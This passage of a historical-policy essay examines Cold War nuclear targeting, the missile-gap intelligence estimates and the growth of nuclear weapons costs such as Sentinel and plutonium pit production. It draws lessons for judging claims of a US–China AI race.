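Apart from rounding, a change in D changes the size of the force by the same proportion no matter how good the weapons are. Raising D from 90 to 99 per cent doubles the force, and lowering it from 90 to 70 cuts it nearly in half. Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, gave these two results to the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, when McNamara visited Omaha in February 1961. A percentage in a secret directive, which few politicians would have thought to question, could justify thousands of weapons or make them unnecessary. Leaders who approve a required success rate for a military AI system will likewise need to ask what the last few percentage points would require.

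Assuming that weapons fail independently overstates the benefit of assigning several to one target. If intelligence has placed a missile site in the wrong valley, all four weapons sent to destroy it will miss. Planners did guard against some shared failures by assigning a submarine missile, a land-based missile and a bomber to the same target.

The planners in Omaha also aimed higher than their instructions required. The Joint Chiefs required at least a 75 per cent chance that weapons would reach the point of release, but the plan averaged 85 per cent. Burke complained in November 1960 that the figure was 97 per cent for 202 aim points. Planners distinguished between the alert force, which could leave at short notice, and the whole force, which needed hours of warning. The figures Burr collected show what each would have done.

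| | Alert force | Whole force |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 1,706 | 3,240 |
| Aim points | 725 | 1,060 |
| Urban and industrial aim points | 130 | 151 |
| Explosive yield (megatons) | about 2,100 | 7,847 |
| Expected deaths | 175 million | 285 million |

The whole force averaged about three weapons per aim point. Estimates of the dead varied. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) also lists 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Poles, for a total of about 214 million. Such estimates are probably too low, because the planners counted blast but not fire. Leaving out fire also made each weapon look weaker than it was, which helped justify sending several.

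### Kistiakowsky's inspection

After losing the argument over who would write the plan, the Navy seems to have arranged for an outsider to read it. George Rathjens, a member of Kistiakowsky's staff, says this in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with George Rathjens, 1986* (1986), though he says he learned some of it later. In Feaver's terms, this was a fire alarm set off by a rival service. Eisenhower signed a letter giving Kistiakowsky nearly the authority of the defence secretary, and Power cooperated only because of the letter.

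While in Omaha, Rathjens used an atlas to find the Soviet city that looked most like Hiroshima, then checked how the plan would attack it. The plan assigned the city one weapon of about four megatons, some 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and three back-ups of more than a megaton each. A few months later McNamara asked a similar question and learned that the official criteria called for three 80-kiloton weapons on a city like Nagasaki, which a single 22-kiloton bomb had wrecked in 1945. York thought the real figure was a total of one megaton.

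In late November, Kistiakowsky told Eisenhower that the plan was the best anyone could expect in the circumstances and advised putting it into effect. But he questioned whether the damage criteria led to overkill and unjustified demands for more forces. He also objected that planners used one target list whether America struck first or second. In a retaliatory strike, some of the five weapons assigned to a bomber base might fall on an airfield whose planes had already left.

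Eisenhower told his naval aide that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". Rathjens, who saw that he was upset, expected SAC to have a new commander within a week and was astonished when nothing happened. The inspection had raised the chance of detection, p, almost to 1, at least briefly, but the chance of punishment stayed near zero. This was partly because Eisenhower was about to leave office, though Rathjens attributed it more to temperament. The report reached the Joint Chiefs on 20 January 1961, the day Eisenhower's term ended, and Power decided to continue under the existing guidance.

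Meanwhile the Air Force had secured the plan's approval. The Army and Navy were arguing that SAC overestimated how many bombers would get through and how hard Soviet factories were to destroy. Kent saw that such disputes could go on for ever, and he proposed to exclude them from the meeting by defining the SIOP as only an assignment of existing weapons to aim points. Whether the strikes would achieve enough, or too much, was a separate question, he reasoned. Power asked an admiral and an Army general for changes to the assignments, accepted every one, and told Defence Secretary Thomas Gates in December that nobody now disputed the plan itself.

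Gates was delighted. When Burke protested that the Joint Chiefs had not formally received the plan, Gates kept everyone in Omaha overnight and said that if even one chief approved it, he would side with that chief. All the chiefs voted for it in the morning. Nearly half a century later, Kent still thought the result had served the country, because separate plans would have been wasteful and might have caused confusion in a crisis. He was probably right. But Kent's manoeuvre also kept the group from discussing how much destruction was enough, a question that a political leader was better placed to answer than anyone else in the room. A month later, General George Decker, the Army's chief of staff, complained that the plan reflected the forces available. He wanted planners to choose more precise objectives first.

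### Options on paper

Miller insisted that the first SIOP gave the president plenty of options, but Rathjens remembered a plan the president could only say yes or no to. The official history shows why they disagreed. SIOP-62 had sixteen options, but they were for different amounts of warning, from an immediate launch of the alert force to a launch of everything after 28 hours, rather than for different kinds of war. When General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, asked whether the plan could leave out China if China was not fighting, Power reportedly replied that he hoped nobody would think of it, because it would "really screw up the plan".

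At the official briefing on 13 September 1961, General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Kennedy that he could hold back some attacks, but that doing so might leave the country's survival in doubt. Wyrick (2016), in *The Evolution of Air and Nuclear Doctrine*, writes that Kennedy dismissed the plan at once, but it remained in force until August 1962. Kennedy's staff had tried to write an alternative during the Berlin crisis that summer. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) outlines a proposal by Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, for a small surprise attack on the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces. Rosenberg finds no sign that it affected the next SIOP. This was perhaps fortunate, since a smaller plan might have made a president more tempted to strike first.

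McNamara had more effect, because he could change the Joint Chiefs' guidance. SIOP-63 divided the targets into nuclear forces, other military forces, and cities with their industry. It offered five options, two for striking first on clear warning of a Soviet attack and three for responding to one. The president could also hold back strikes on China or eastern Europe. But each option added targets to the one before, and all of them used thousands of weapons. An insider later called them "five choices for massive retaliation". The plan aimed about 80 weapons at greater Moscow.

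Strategic Air Command (SAC) reasonably objected to finer choices. To hold weapons back and launch them later, commanders would need communications that survived the first attack, and they did not expect to have them. SAC's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964), the official account of this revision, also expresses doubt that the Soviet Union would spare cities just because America did. Retargeting was slow as well. Until the mid-1970s, giving the Minuteman force new targets could take 90 days. A system introduced in 1975 and 1976 could retarget one missile in 36 minutes.

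McNamara had more control over weapons purchases than over war plans. He refused requests that would have doubled the stockpile by the end of the decade, but put little effort into making the SIOP more selective. Freedman and Michaels (2019) conclude in *Operational Nuclear Strategy* that, despite the debate in Washington, the only strategy that would have mattered in practice was the one SAC made in Omaha.

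Miller returned there as deputy director in 1973 and asked to see the guidance. He says his staff brought him the same sheet he had filed in 1960, with his own pen marks on it. His story can't be the whole truth, because the Joint Chiefs issued new guidance in 1961. He also recalls that the 1960 guidance put cities first, but the final version Burr describes set no order of priority. Still, Rosenberg agrees with his main point that the plan barely changed in substance before the mid-1970s.

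Richard Nixon was the first president to ask the Pentagon directly for limited nuclear options. His directive of January 1974, NSDM-242, called for smaller strikes that might allow a war to stop before it destroyed both countries. Miller remembers that the target lists grew sharply under the new guidance from Defence Secretary James Schlesinger, although he thought Schlesinger had probably expected to shorten them. Limited options did not reach decision-makers until the late 1970s and early 1980s. Presidents Carter and Reagan issued their own directives, PD-59 and NSDD-13, which the National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020) describes as attempts to direct targeting from the top.

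### Opening the target list

All these presidents gave instructions about a target list that few civilians could examine. The planners had created a special category of secrecy for it in 1960, Extremely Sensitive Information, and as late as 2004 Burr thought it possible that no civilian official had ever seen the SIOP itself. Earlier civilians had mostly rewritten the guidance and trusted the planners in Omaha to apply it. But between 1989 and 1991 a group of Pentagon civilians, backed by Defence Secretary Dick Cheney, obtained the target data and checked them against the guidance. They cut the list, though some of the cut would have happened anyway because eastern Europe was leaving the Soviet alliance.

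General Lee Butler, who took command of SAC in January 1991, reviewed the targets from the military side. In speeches after he retired, he said that the plan had contained more than 12,000 targets and that he had looked at every one. He doubted that anyone had done this before, because separate groups handled separate sections of the plan. He thought the number of weapons assigned to some targets was absurd. Butler was by then campaigning to abolish nuclear weapons, and hindsight may have made his account harsher. But he was criticising plans he had been responsible for, and his description of repeated strikes on the same target closely matches what Rathjens found with an atlas thirty years earlier.

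### How far the Air Force was to blame

In *To Kill Nations* (2015), the historian Edward Kaplan argues that Air Force leaders were more responsible than their critics say, and that their strategy was a reasoned response to the early nuclear age. No defence could be sure of stopping every bomber, so the best way to protect American cities was to destroy Soviet bombers before they took off, which required a fast and very heavy attack.

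Much of the record supports him. The Joint Chiefs, including the Navy's chief, had made Soviet nuclear forces the first priority in 1950. Eisenhower wanted a simultaneous first blow, and he believed a more terrible prospect would better deter the Soviet Union. According to Rosenberg, Eisenhower also knew that Democrats in Congress would attack any explicit limit as weakness. Miller, who did not favor large arsenals, said that if Kistiakowsky thought the plan was overkill, he should have got the president to change the guidance.

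Kaplan's defence is much less convincing about quantities. No president told the planners in Omaha to exceed the Joint Chiefs' minimum for delivery, or to leave fire damage out of their calculations. Rathjens pointed out that deterrence hardly depends on whether a target has a 50 or a 90 per cent chance of destruction, but a service that wants more bombers gains a great deal from the higher figure. Admiral Roy Johnson, Power's deputy in Omaha from 1961 to 1963, thought that overkill had built up SAC's prestige and budget. Johnson was a Navy officer, and rivalry with the Air Force may have influenced his view. But Wyrick, an Air Force officer, also describes an organisation that had cut itself off from critics, rewarded loyalty and generated its own need for more weapons.

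The plan also outlasted the strategic argument for it. In September 1963 an official study group told Kennedy that even if America struck first, enough Soviet weapons would survive to cause unacceptable losses. McNamara agreed that striking first was no longer acceptable. In 1960 officers could reasonably have defended SIOP-62 as the best protection available, but that was hard to argue after 1963. Planners in Omaha still kept aiming several weapons at the same target well into the 1970s.

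## Threat estimates: the missile gap and today's claims of an AI gap

The planners in Omaha drew their target lists from estimates of Soviet strength, and presidents used similar estimates to decide how many weapons to buy. The Air Force helped write those estimates, even though alarming ones would bring it more bombers and missiles. Few people outside the agencies had the clearances to check the estimates.

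A small change in an estimate can decide whether a country races. If racing would prevent defeat, it makes sense roughly when

r × L > c

where r is the chance that the rival is racing, L is the harm from being beaten, and c is the cost and danger of racing. Suppose L is 100 and c is 10. Leaders should then race if r is above 10 per cent, and an agency that persuades them to raise r from 5 to 15 per cent has in effect made the decision for them. When L is very large, even an honest analyst will favour racing on thin evidence.

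The first big scare was about bombers. *Are you really in a race?* (2022), by the catastrophic-risk researcher Haydn Belfield, describes it. Between 1954 and 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States expanded its own fleet to more than 2,500 bombers. The Soviet Union had about 30 of its new M-4 bombers in 1956 and built only 93 in total. The comparison is slightly unfair because the M-4 was only one of several Soviet bombers.

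### Counting missiles nobody could see

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a warhead to the United States. Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, followed in October. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact in June.

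*Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter that was declassified in 2011, describes a review of the evidence by outside engineers. The engineers had expected the Soviet Union to have carried out 30 to 40 test flights by the summer of 1959, but it had carried out only 25, so they concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace. The agencies accepted this but still assumed that the missile under test, the SS-6, would go into service in large numbers.

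They disagreed about how many launchers the Soviet Union would have by mid-1963. The table shows their estimates, compared with the true number of 91.

| Date of estimate | CIA director or majority | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | no separate figure | 640 |
| August 1960 | 400 | 200 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | same as majority | about 250 |

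Since hardly anyone had seen a launch site, the forecasts rested largely on beliefs about what Soviet leaders wanted. Major General James Walsh, the head of Air Force intelligence, thought they wanted decisive superiority. Most of the other agencies thought they wanted enough missiles to deter an attack, or to strike first if one seemed imminent. In the August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the agencies also tried to calculate how many missiles the Soviets would need to attack American bomber bases. The result varied so much with the assumptions that they could not base a forecast on it.

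Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes in that estimate and say that these supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The Air Force wanted more missiles and bombers. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, had a reason to doubt the threat, and their forecasts were closer to the truth. But self-interest can't explain the whole error. The Army and Navy still expected more than twice the real number, and the CIA, which had no missiles to buy, expected more than four times the real number.

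The agencies had one good clue, which was how little they could find. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, estimated that building a force of about 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, but nobody could find them. The Air Force replied that American spy planes had not covered enough of the Soviet Union. Army intelligence objected that the lack of evidence was itself evidence, and that ignoring it led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

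The Air Force also had not shared its long list of suspected launch sites with the committee responsible for missile intelligence. The committee's chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to demand the evidence from his own service. A working group reviewed about 95 locations in the spring of 1960 and could confirm only the Soviet test range. It judged four others possible and none probable.

### The photographs and the spy

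The U-2, a high-flying spy plane, might have settled the matter earlier. On 1 May 1960 Francis Gary Powers set off to photograph several suspected sites, including two that later proved to be real, but the Soviet Union shot him down and President Eisenhower's government stopped the flights. In August an American satellite called Corona returned its first usable film. Its pictures were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground, and in December it photographed an ICBM site for the first time.

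More evidence came in October 1960, when a new Soviet missile exploded at the test range and Moscow announced that the head of its missile forces had died in an air crash. CIA analysts noticed an unusual number of flights to the range and gradually worked out that the missile was not an SS-6. The Soviet Union was developing a more practical missile than the SS-6, which needed enormous support facilities and used a fuel that crews could not store in it for long. In May 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet intelligence colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force barely existed.

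In *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (21 September 1961), the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 long-range launchers. Only the Air Force dissented, putting the figure at about 50 that summer. The other agencies' estimate was now fairly close to the true number, and their new forecast for 1963 proved accurate. They had also always been at least partly right about the danger, because the Soviet Union had some 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of western Europe.

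### Kennedy's campaign and the thousand missiles

By then, claims of a missile gap had helped elect Kennedy. In January 1960 Defence Secretary Thomas Gates told a closed congressional hearing that there was no gap. A week later Allen Dulles, the CIA director, defended the new figures before two Senate committees, whose members openly disbelieved him. Kennedy, then a senator, made the gap a theme of his campaign. According to Military Wiki, a volunteer-written site, Dulles told him about the rival estimates that July. The briefing could hardly have settled the question, since the CIA was about to forecast 400 Soviet launchers by 1963 and the Air Force 700. Belfield thinks it remains unclear how much Kennedy believed in the gap and how much he simply found it useful.

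In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara says he needed only three or four weeks in office to find that the gap favoured America. He told reporters this, thinking he was off the record, and Republicans asked, perhaps as a joke, to rerun the election. He remembers about 6,000 American strategic warheads against 300 Soviet ones. He probably makes the discovery sound too easy, since in June the agencies were still estimating 50 to 100 Soviet launchers. He also insists that the Air Force made its estimate in good faith.

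Before Sputnik, Eisenhower had thought 20 to 40 long-range missiles would be enough. By November 1961, two months after the agencies cut their estimate, the government had 600 Minuteman missiles on order. That month, General Maxwell Taylor told President Kennedy in a memorandum that McNamara wanted to order 100 more and the Air Force 600 more. The Army and Navy, which had made the low estimates of Soviet strength, also asked for only 100, according to an earlier draft memorandum from McNamara to Kennedy.

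McNamara recalls that during a 1962 visit to a missile base, the commander of Strategic Air Command began a sentence with "when we get the 10,000 Minutemen". Kennedy interrupted to ask if that was really the number. McNamara told him it was 1,000. The Air Force's chief of staff had already cut the commander's request to 3,000. The country had 1,000 Minuteman missiles on alert by the end of 1967, according to the National Park Service's *Backbone of the US Nuclear Arsenal*.

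The historian Desmond Ball, in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), explains that number as a bargain with the Air Force and Congress. Carl Kaysen, who argued against it inside the White House, gives a similar account in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. He and Wiesner, the science adviser, thought 500 or 600 missiles would be enough. He says McNamara also had to consider what Kennedy and other Democrats had said in the campaign, and that the Air Force still rejected the lower estimates. McNamara remembers constant pressure from Congress to buy more.

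McNamara's defence is that missiles took five to seven years to build, so he had to plan for the Soviet force of the late 1960s. Because nobody could know what that force would be, he planned for a plausible worst case. He says Kaysen planned for the most likely case and "may well have been right".

The budget papers suggest that the size of the missile force was a bargain between McNamara and the services. McNamara justified the force in 1961 mainly by the need to hit Soviet weapons, in 1962 by the need to limit damage to the United States, and in 1963 by the need to be sure of destroying Soviet society in response to an attack. But the planned total of land-based and submarine missiles changed little, from 1,987 to 2,163 and then 1,972, while the estimated number of Soviet targets fell from 1,775 to 1,540. An official who compared the plans suspected that McNamara had chosen the lowest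 numbers the services would accept.

The same official examined McNamara's worst case in the 1963 plan, which then called for 1,200 Minuteman missiles. The worst case required six separate things to go wrong at once. Even if each had a 50 per cent chance of going wrong and they were independent, the chance of all six was 1 in 64. Under the expected assumptions, increasing the force from 950 to 1,200 missiles would have raised Soviet deaths from 68 to 71 per cent of the population.

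McNamara restrained the Air Force, which got a tenth of the missiles its most ambitious general wanted. But a false estimate had inflated the starting number in the argument over how many to build. Correcting the estimate did not bring that number back down, because the Minuteman orders, the campaign promises and the Air Force's expectations remained.

### Szilárd and Ellsberg

Belfield uses the missile gap and the first atomic bomb to warn AI researchers against joining a race that may not exist. Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. Fear of a German bomb changed his mind, and in August 1939 he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to start an American programme. The American project went on without a German rival after June 1942, when Germany decided against a full bomb project, partly because it would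 take three or four years and the materials were needed elsewhere.

Daniel Ellsberg arrived at RAND in the summer of 1958, when forecasts of Soviet missiles were at their most alarming. He worked seventy-hour weeks and did not join the generous pension plan, because he doubted he would live to collect. When he learned in 1961 how few missiles the Soviet Union had, he concluded he had spent years on the wrong problem.

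Belfield concludes that people should check whether they are really in a race and be suspicious of secrecy, and that scientists should not give up their influence too easily. Checking would not have helped Szilárd in 1939, because Germany did not decide against a full bomb programme until almost three years later. Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to begin. His advice fits 1944 better, when the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that there was no German bomb programme and left the Manhattan Project. He was the only scientist to leave for that reason, although one of Belfield's readers points out that his colleagues had the same information. By then the project was continuing without its original justification, as the Minuteman programme did after 1961.

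Belfield also goes too far in saying that the Soviet Union decided against an ICBM build-up in 1958. In September 1961 the agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had decided to build few SS-6s and move quickly to a better missile, but still wanted several hundred launchers. The Soviet Union was still racing, but more slowly. Belfield, following Ellsberg, dates the discovery that the Soviet Union had only four ICBMs to the June 1961 estimate, but at that time the agencies still put the number at 50 or more.

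His warning about secrecy is well founded. The Air Force's private list of sites helped a weak argument survive, and few people outside the agencies could challenge the estimates. But disclosure also had risks. Joseph Alsop, a newspaper columnist, published the main finding four days after the September estimate, and in October McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced American superiority in a speech. Belfield thinks the speech humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. He also links it to the enormous Soviet bomb test nine days afterwards, but preparations for that test must have begun before the speech.

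The evidence that scientists can stop a race is much weaker. They helped start the atomic project, but Rotblat's departure did not slow it. In 1949 Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and other leading physicists opposed building the hydrogen bomb. They were overruled and kept working for the government. Belfield may be right that a mass departure would have had more effect, but scientists never tried one.

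Another reader objected that Belfield had chosen two cases that suited him. Belfield replied that he was offering a cautionary tale and made no claim about which mistake is more common. Governments also underestimate their rivals. The Soviet Union, helped greatly by spies, tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than American officials expected. If Germany had been building a bomb in 1942, American scepticism might have been catastrophic. Leaders who underestimate a rival may also waste the time available for an agreement, because they think they have more of it.

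### Measuring an AI gap

In 2022 Belfield imagined AI researchers becoming convinced that a rival, most likely China, had more than a 10 per cent chance of reaching human-level AI first. They might then support a national sprint costing about $84 billion a year, the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project at its peak. American companies now spend far more than that on AI, so a sprint no longer depends on a government deciding that China has started one. But estimates of China's position still affect whether the US government will slow the companies down.

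Most of the organisations that make or publicise such estimates have some interest in the result. An American AI company benefits if officials believe its lead is small and regulation would erase it. A chipmaker that wants to sell to China benefits if officials believe export controls have failed. Researchers who want a pause in AI development have reason to prefer estimates that show an American lead large enough to allow one. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines test results into an index of capability, has less to gain from any particular answer. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Its results can reveal a gap in hacking but leave the gap in other skills unknown.

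Researchers often express the gap in months, by finding when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score. If a Chinese model released in June matches an American one from the previous November, the lag is seven months. The estimate depends on the test, and a company can train its model to do well on a popular one. A seven-month lag also matters more when the technology is changing quickly.

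Public models are still much easier to measure than Soviet missiles. US officials could not test an SS-6 themselves, but a laboratory can put the same questions to a Chinese and an American model and publish the answers. Another laboratory that disagrees can repeat the test. Similar checks would soon have discredited the Air Force's private list of launch sites.

The AI systems a country does not release are difficult to assess. A public model shows only the least that its makers can do, because they may have a better one inside the company or in a secret government project. Another of Belfield's readers suggested that claims of superiority may be harder to verify for software than for weapons. Large data centres are visible from space, as launch sites were, but a photograph doesn't show which chips are inside or what they are doing. If spies can copy a finished model, a lead of many months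 could disappear in a day, and tests of public models would give no warning.

Test scores are also weak evidence of intentions. The SS-6 was a good rocket, and the agencies' biggest mistake was to assume that the Soviet Union would therefore build hundreds of them. A strong Chinese model does not show that China's government has ordered a sprint or that its army can use the model. Belfield suggests looking for other signs: whether leading researchers stop publishing, whether government spending changes, and where computing power is located and how it is used. He also cites the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, which found that more than 85 per cent of Chinese doctoral students in the United States intended to stay, and that they generally did.

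Inlow's method would suit this work. He asked what a large missile programme would need, then looked for the workers and factories. An agency that believes China is sprinting could likewise say in advance how many chips and researchers and how much electricity a sprint would take, and what it would expect to find if it were wrong. Leaders could then require it to give its evidence to a rival agency, as the Air Force eventually had to do with its list of launch sites.

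## Money: why nuclear programmes became oversized, late and over budget

The thousand Minuteman missiles were only one part of American spending on nuclear weapons. *Atomic Audit*, a 1998 study edited by Stephen Schwartz, put the total from 1940 to 1996 at nearly $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars. The stockpile peaked in 1967 at about 31,000 warheads, but warheads accounted for only about 7 per cent of the spending. Most of the money paid for the bombers, missiles and submarines that carried them and for the crews that kept them ready.

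Nuclear spending is rising again. Every two years the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, projects nuclear spending for the next ten years. CBO (2025) projects $946 billion for 2025 to 2034, up from the $348 billion projection that Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2015. The figures in between come from CBO's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2019 to 2028*, the Arms Control Association's *Projected Cost of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Rises* and CBO (2025).

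| Years covered | Projected cost ($ billion) | Average per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | 348 | 35 |
| 2017–2026 | 400 | 40 |
| 2019–2028 | 494 | 49 |
| 2021–2030 | 634 | 63 |
| 2023–2032 | 756 | 76 |
| 2025–2034 | 946 | 95 |

The table overstates the growth in costs because its figures include inflation and each new projection drops two cheap early years and adds two expensive later ones. Of the $190 billion rise between the last two projections, CBO attributes $93 billion to higher costs in the years that both cover, $65 billion to the change of dates and the rest to a larger allowance for overruns. CBO now adds $129 billion, or 16 per cent, to the official plans for overruns because similar programmes have usually cost more than planned.

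### How a programme grows

Overruns often begin with a first estimate that is too low. A service that wants a new weapon has to persuade Congress to start it, and a low figure helps. The officers who gave the figure will probably have moved to other jobs by the time anyone can check it. The estimate can also be too low when everyone is honest. Suppose several companies estimate the cost of a missile, and their errors are random, with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. If the government picks the lowest of three estimates, that estimate will on average be about 17 per cent below the true cost. The lowest of five will be about 23 per cent below.

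The contract then determines who pays for the error. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the company's allowable costs plus a fee. If the company expects to spend $100 million, with a fixed fee of $8 million, and ends up spending $180 million, the government pays $188 million. Under a fixed price of $108 million, the company would lose $72 million. Governments accept cost reimbursement because nobody knows how to price something that has never existed, so a careful company would refuse a fixed price or add a huge margin. Northrop Grumman's contract to develop the Sentinel missile reimburses its costs, with a fee that shrinks if they overrun. On the B-21 bomber, the company agreed to fixed prices for the early production aircraft, and by spring 2025 it had recorded losses of about $2 billion on them.

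The armed services also had little reason to economise on warheads. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for them from its own budget, as the Energy Department does today, so an extra warhead cost the service that ordered it almost nothing.

Rivalry between the military services produced duplicate weapons. In the 1950s the Army developed a medium-range missile called Jupiter while the Air Force developed Thor, which did much the same job. The government deployed both, Thor in Britain and Jupiter in Italy and Turkey. Los Alamos also gained a competitor when the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952. Competition between the laboratories probably improved their designs, and it gave the government a second opinion on technical claims. But each laboratory needed new warheads to design to keep its staff.

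Once work on a weapons programme begins, it creates supporters in Congress. According to Northrop Grumman, the Sentinel missile programme employs more than 10,000 people and 500 suppliers across the United States (Interfax, *ВВС США утвердило намеченное на 2027 год первое летное испытание МБР Sentinel*). Senators from the states with missile bases have their own group, the ICBM Coalition, which resists cuts. It is less clear how many votes such spending changes. James Lindsay, a political scientist who studied congressional votes on strategic weapons, found in 1990 that members' general views on defence mattered far more than money spent in their states. His finding weakens the popular idea that contractors win a majority by placing a factory in every district. But recorded votes don't show the cuts that officials never proposed because they expected a fight, and a few senators on the right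 committee can protect a programme without persuading the rest.

A weapons programme gets harder to cancel as spending on it grows, even for leaders who ignore what they have already spent. Suppose a weapon is worth $12 billion to the country, and the agency that wants it estimates that it will cost $10 billion. After spending $8 billion, the government learns that finishing it will take another $9 billion. Spending $9 billion more for a $12 billion benefit makes sense, so the agency gets a weapon that the government would have rejected had it known the full cost of $17 billion at the start.

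Cancelling contracts also costs money. In late 2026 the White House warned Congress that failing to fund missile orders from Lockheed Martin and RTX could lead to more than $10 billion in cancellation fees, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Warns US Taxpayers Could Owe Lockheed Martin and RTX*. The Pentagon had not completed the agreements, so it did not yet owe the money. Todd Harrison, a defence budget analyst, questioned whether the warning was accurate or posturing. Ending the Army's Future Combat Systems, a $160 billion plan for new vehicles and networks, had cost only about $1 billion in fees.

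### Sentinel

The Sentinel missile is meant to replace the Minuteman III, a descendant of the missiles Kennedy ordered. The programme began in September 2016 and entered development in September 2020. Boeing had withdrawn in 2019, leaving Northrop Grumman as the only bidder. The Pentagon expected the whole programme to cost $78 billion in 2020 dollars.

The Pentagon's estimate for Sentinel fell at first, to $71 billion in the 2024 budget, 9 per cent below the original, according to figures reproduced by CBO. A year later it was $106 billion, and the estimate for construction had nearly trebled, from $6.9 billion to $19 billion. In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that Sentinel had exceeded the limit on cost growth set by the Nunn-McCurdy Act. In July the Pentagon finished the review that the law requires and put the total at $141 billion, 81 per cent above the original. The average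 cost per missile, including its share of the silos and other works, had risen from $118 million to $214 million. Most of the recent growth came from the silos, the launch centres and the changeover between missiles, and much less came from the missile itself.

After a breach of this size, the law requires the Pentagon to cancel the programme unless it certifies, among other things, that the weapon is essential and that nothing cheaper would do the job. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, certified Sentinel partly because he found no alternative that was as viable and cost less, as Breaking Defense reported. He also withdrew the programme's approval for full development and ordered the Air Force to restructure it.

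Steve Fetter, who had proposed keeping the Minuteman III instead, disagrees in War on the Rocks' *Forced Into the Right Decision?*. He accepts that the old missile would also have needed much of the silo work, but he has little doubt that extending its life would have cost far less through the 2030s. Because of Sentinel's delays, the Air Force may have to keep the Minuteman III until 2050, fourteen years longer than planned, according to *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The country would then pay to extend the old missile as well as to build the new one.

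By late 2026 work on the Sentinel missile was going better than work on its silos. In February GAO had found that software development was behind schedule and that the first flight was expected in March 2028, about four years late. In September the Air Force was preparing for a test flight in June 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Design for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'*. But in October the Air Force announced that its plan to reuse the Minuteman sites "could not be carried forward" and that it would build many new silos, according to The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos*. The Air Force did not say how much this would cost. It expects to finish the environmental review of the new plan in spring 2028, well over a year after the Pentagon had hoped to reapprove the programme.

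New cost figures were also delayed. In February 2026 officials promised them by the end of the year, according to Defense One's *Cost estimate for new Sentinel ICBM plan won't arrive until year's end* (2026). In April General Dale White, who oversees the programme, told senators they would be ready that summer, according to *Sentinel cost estimate to be provided this summer* (Salem, 2026). They were still not ready in September, though the Pentagon hoped to approve full development again in December.

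The law forces the Pentagon to report rising estimates to Congress, so the chance of detecting this overrun (p in Feaver's terms) was close to 1. But the law's only serious punishment is to cancel the missile. That would hurt the Air Force and leaders who want the missile equally, so punishment (q) is very unlikely.

### Plutonium pits and the MOX plant

Sentinel's new warhead needs new pits, the plutonium cores that set off a nuclear explosion. The United States made them by the thousand at Rocky Flats in Colorado until 1989, when production stopped because of safety and environmental violations. Congress has since required the Energy Department to be able to make 80 a year by 2030. In 2018 the department decided to make 30 a year at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant on its Savannah River site in South Carolina.

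Hardly anyone outside the programme expected it to meet its deadline. In 2019 the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, could find no successful project by the same agency that had cost more than $700 million and begun operating in less than sixteen years. The department admitted in 2021 that Savannah River would miss its 2030 deadline, and its cost estimate for that plant rose from $6.9–11.1 billion that year to $18–25 billion in 2024. Los Alamos completed its first pit approved for the stockpile in October 2024.

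GAO's most damaging finding, published in January 2023, was that the department had neither a full cost estimate nor a complete schedule for making 80 pits a year. Congress had set that target, and the department had already spent billions on it. GAO added up the costs it could find in budget documents and got at least $18 billion to $24 billion. CBO later raised its ten-year projection for the weapons laboratories and their supporting activities by 31 per cent in two years, partly because of new production facilities.

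How soon the country needs new pits is disputed. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, judged in 2006 that most existing types would last at least a century. Thousands of used pits are also stored in Texas. But in 2019 JASON urged the government to restart production as quickly as possible, because it was less sure how pits would behave as they aged further. Both views support having a working factory, but the first gives much less support to the target of 80 pits a year or the 2030 deadline.

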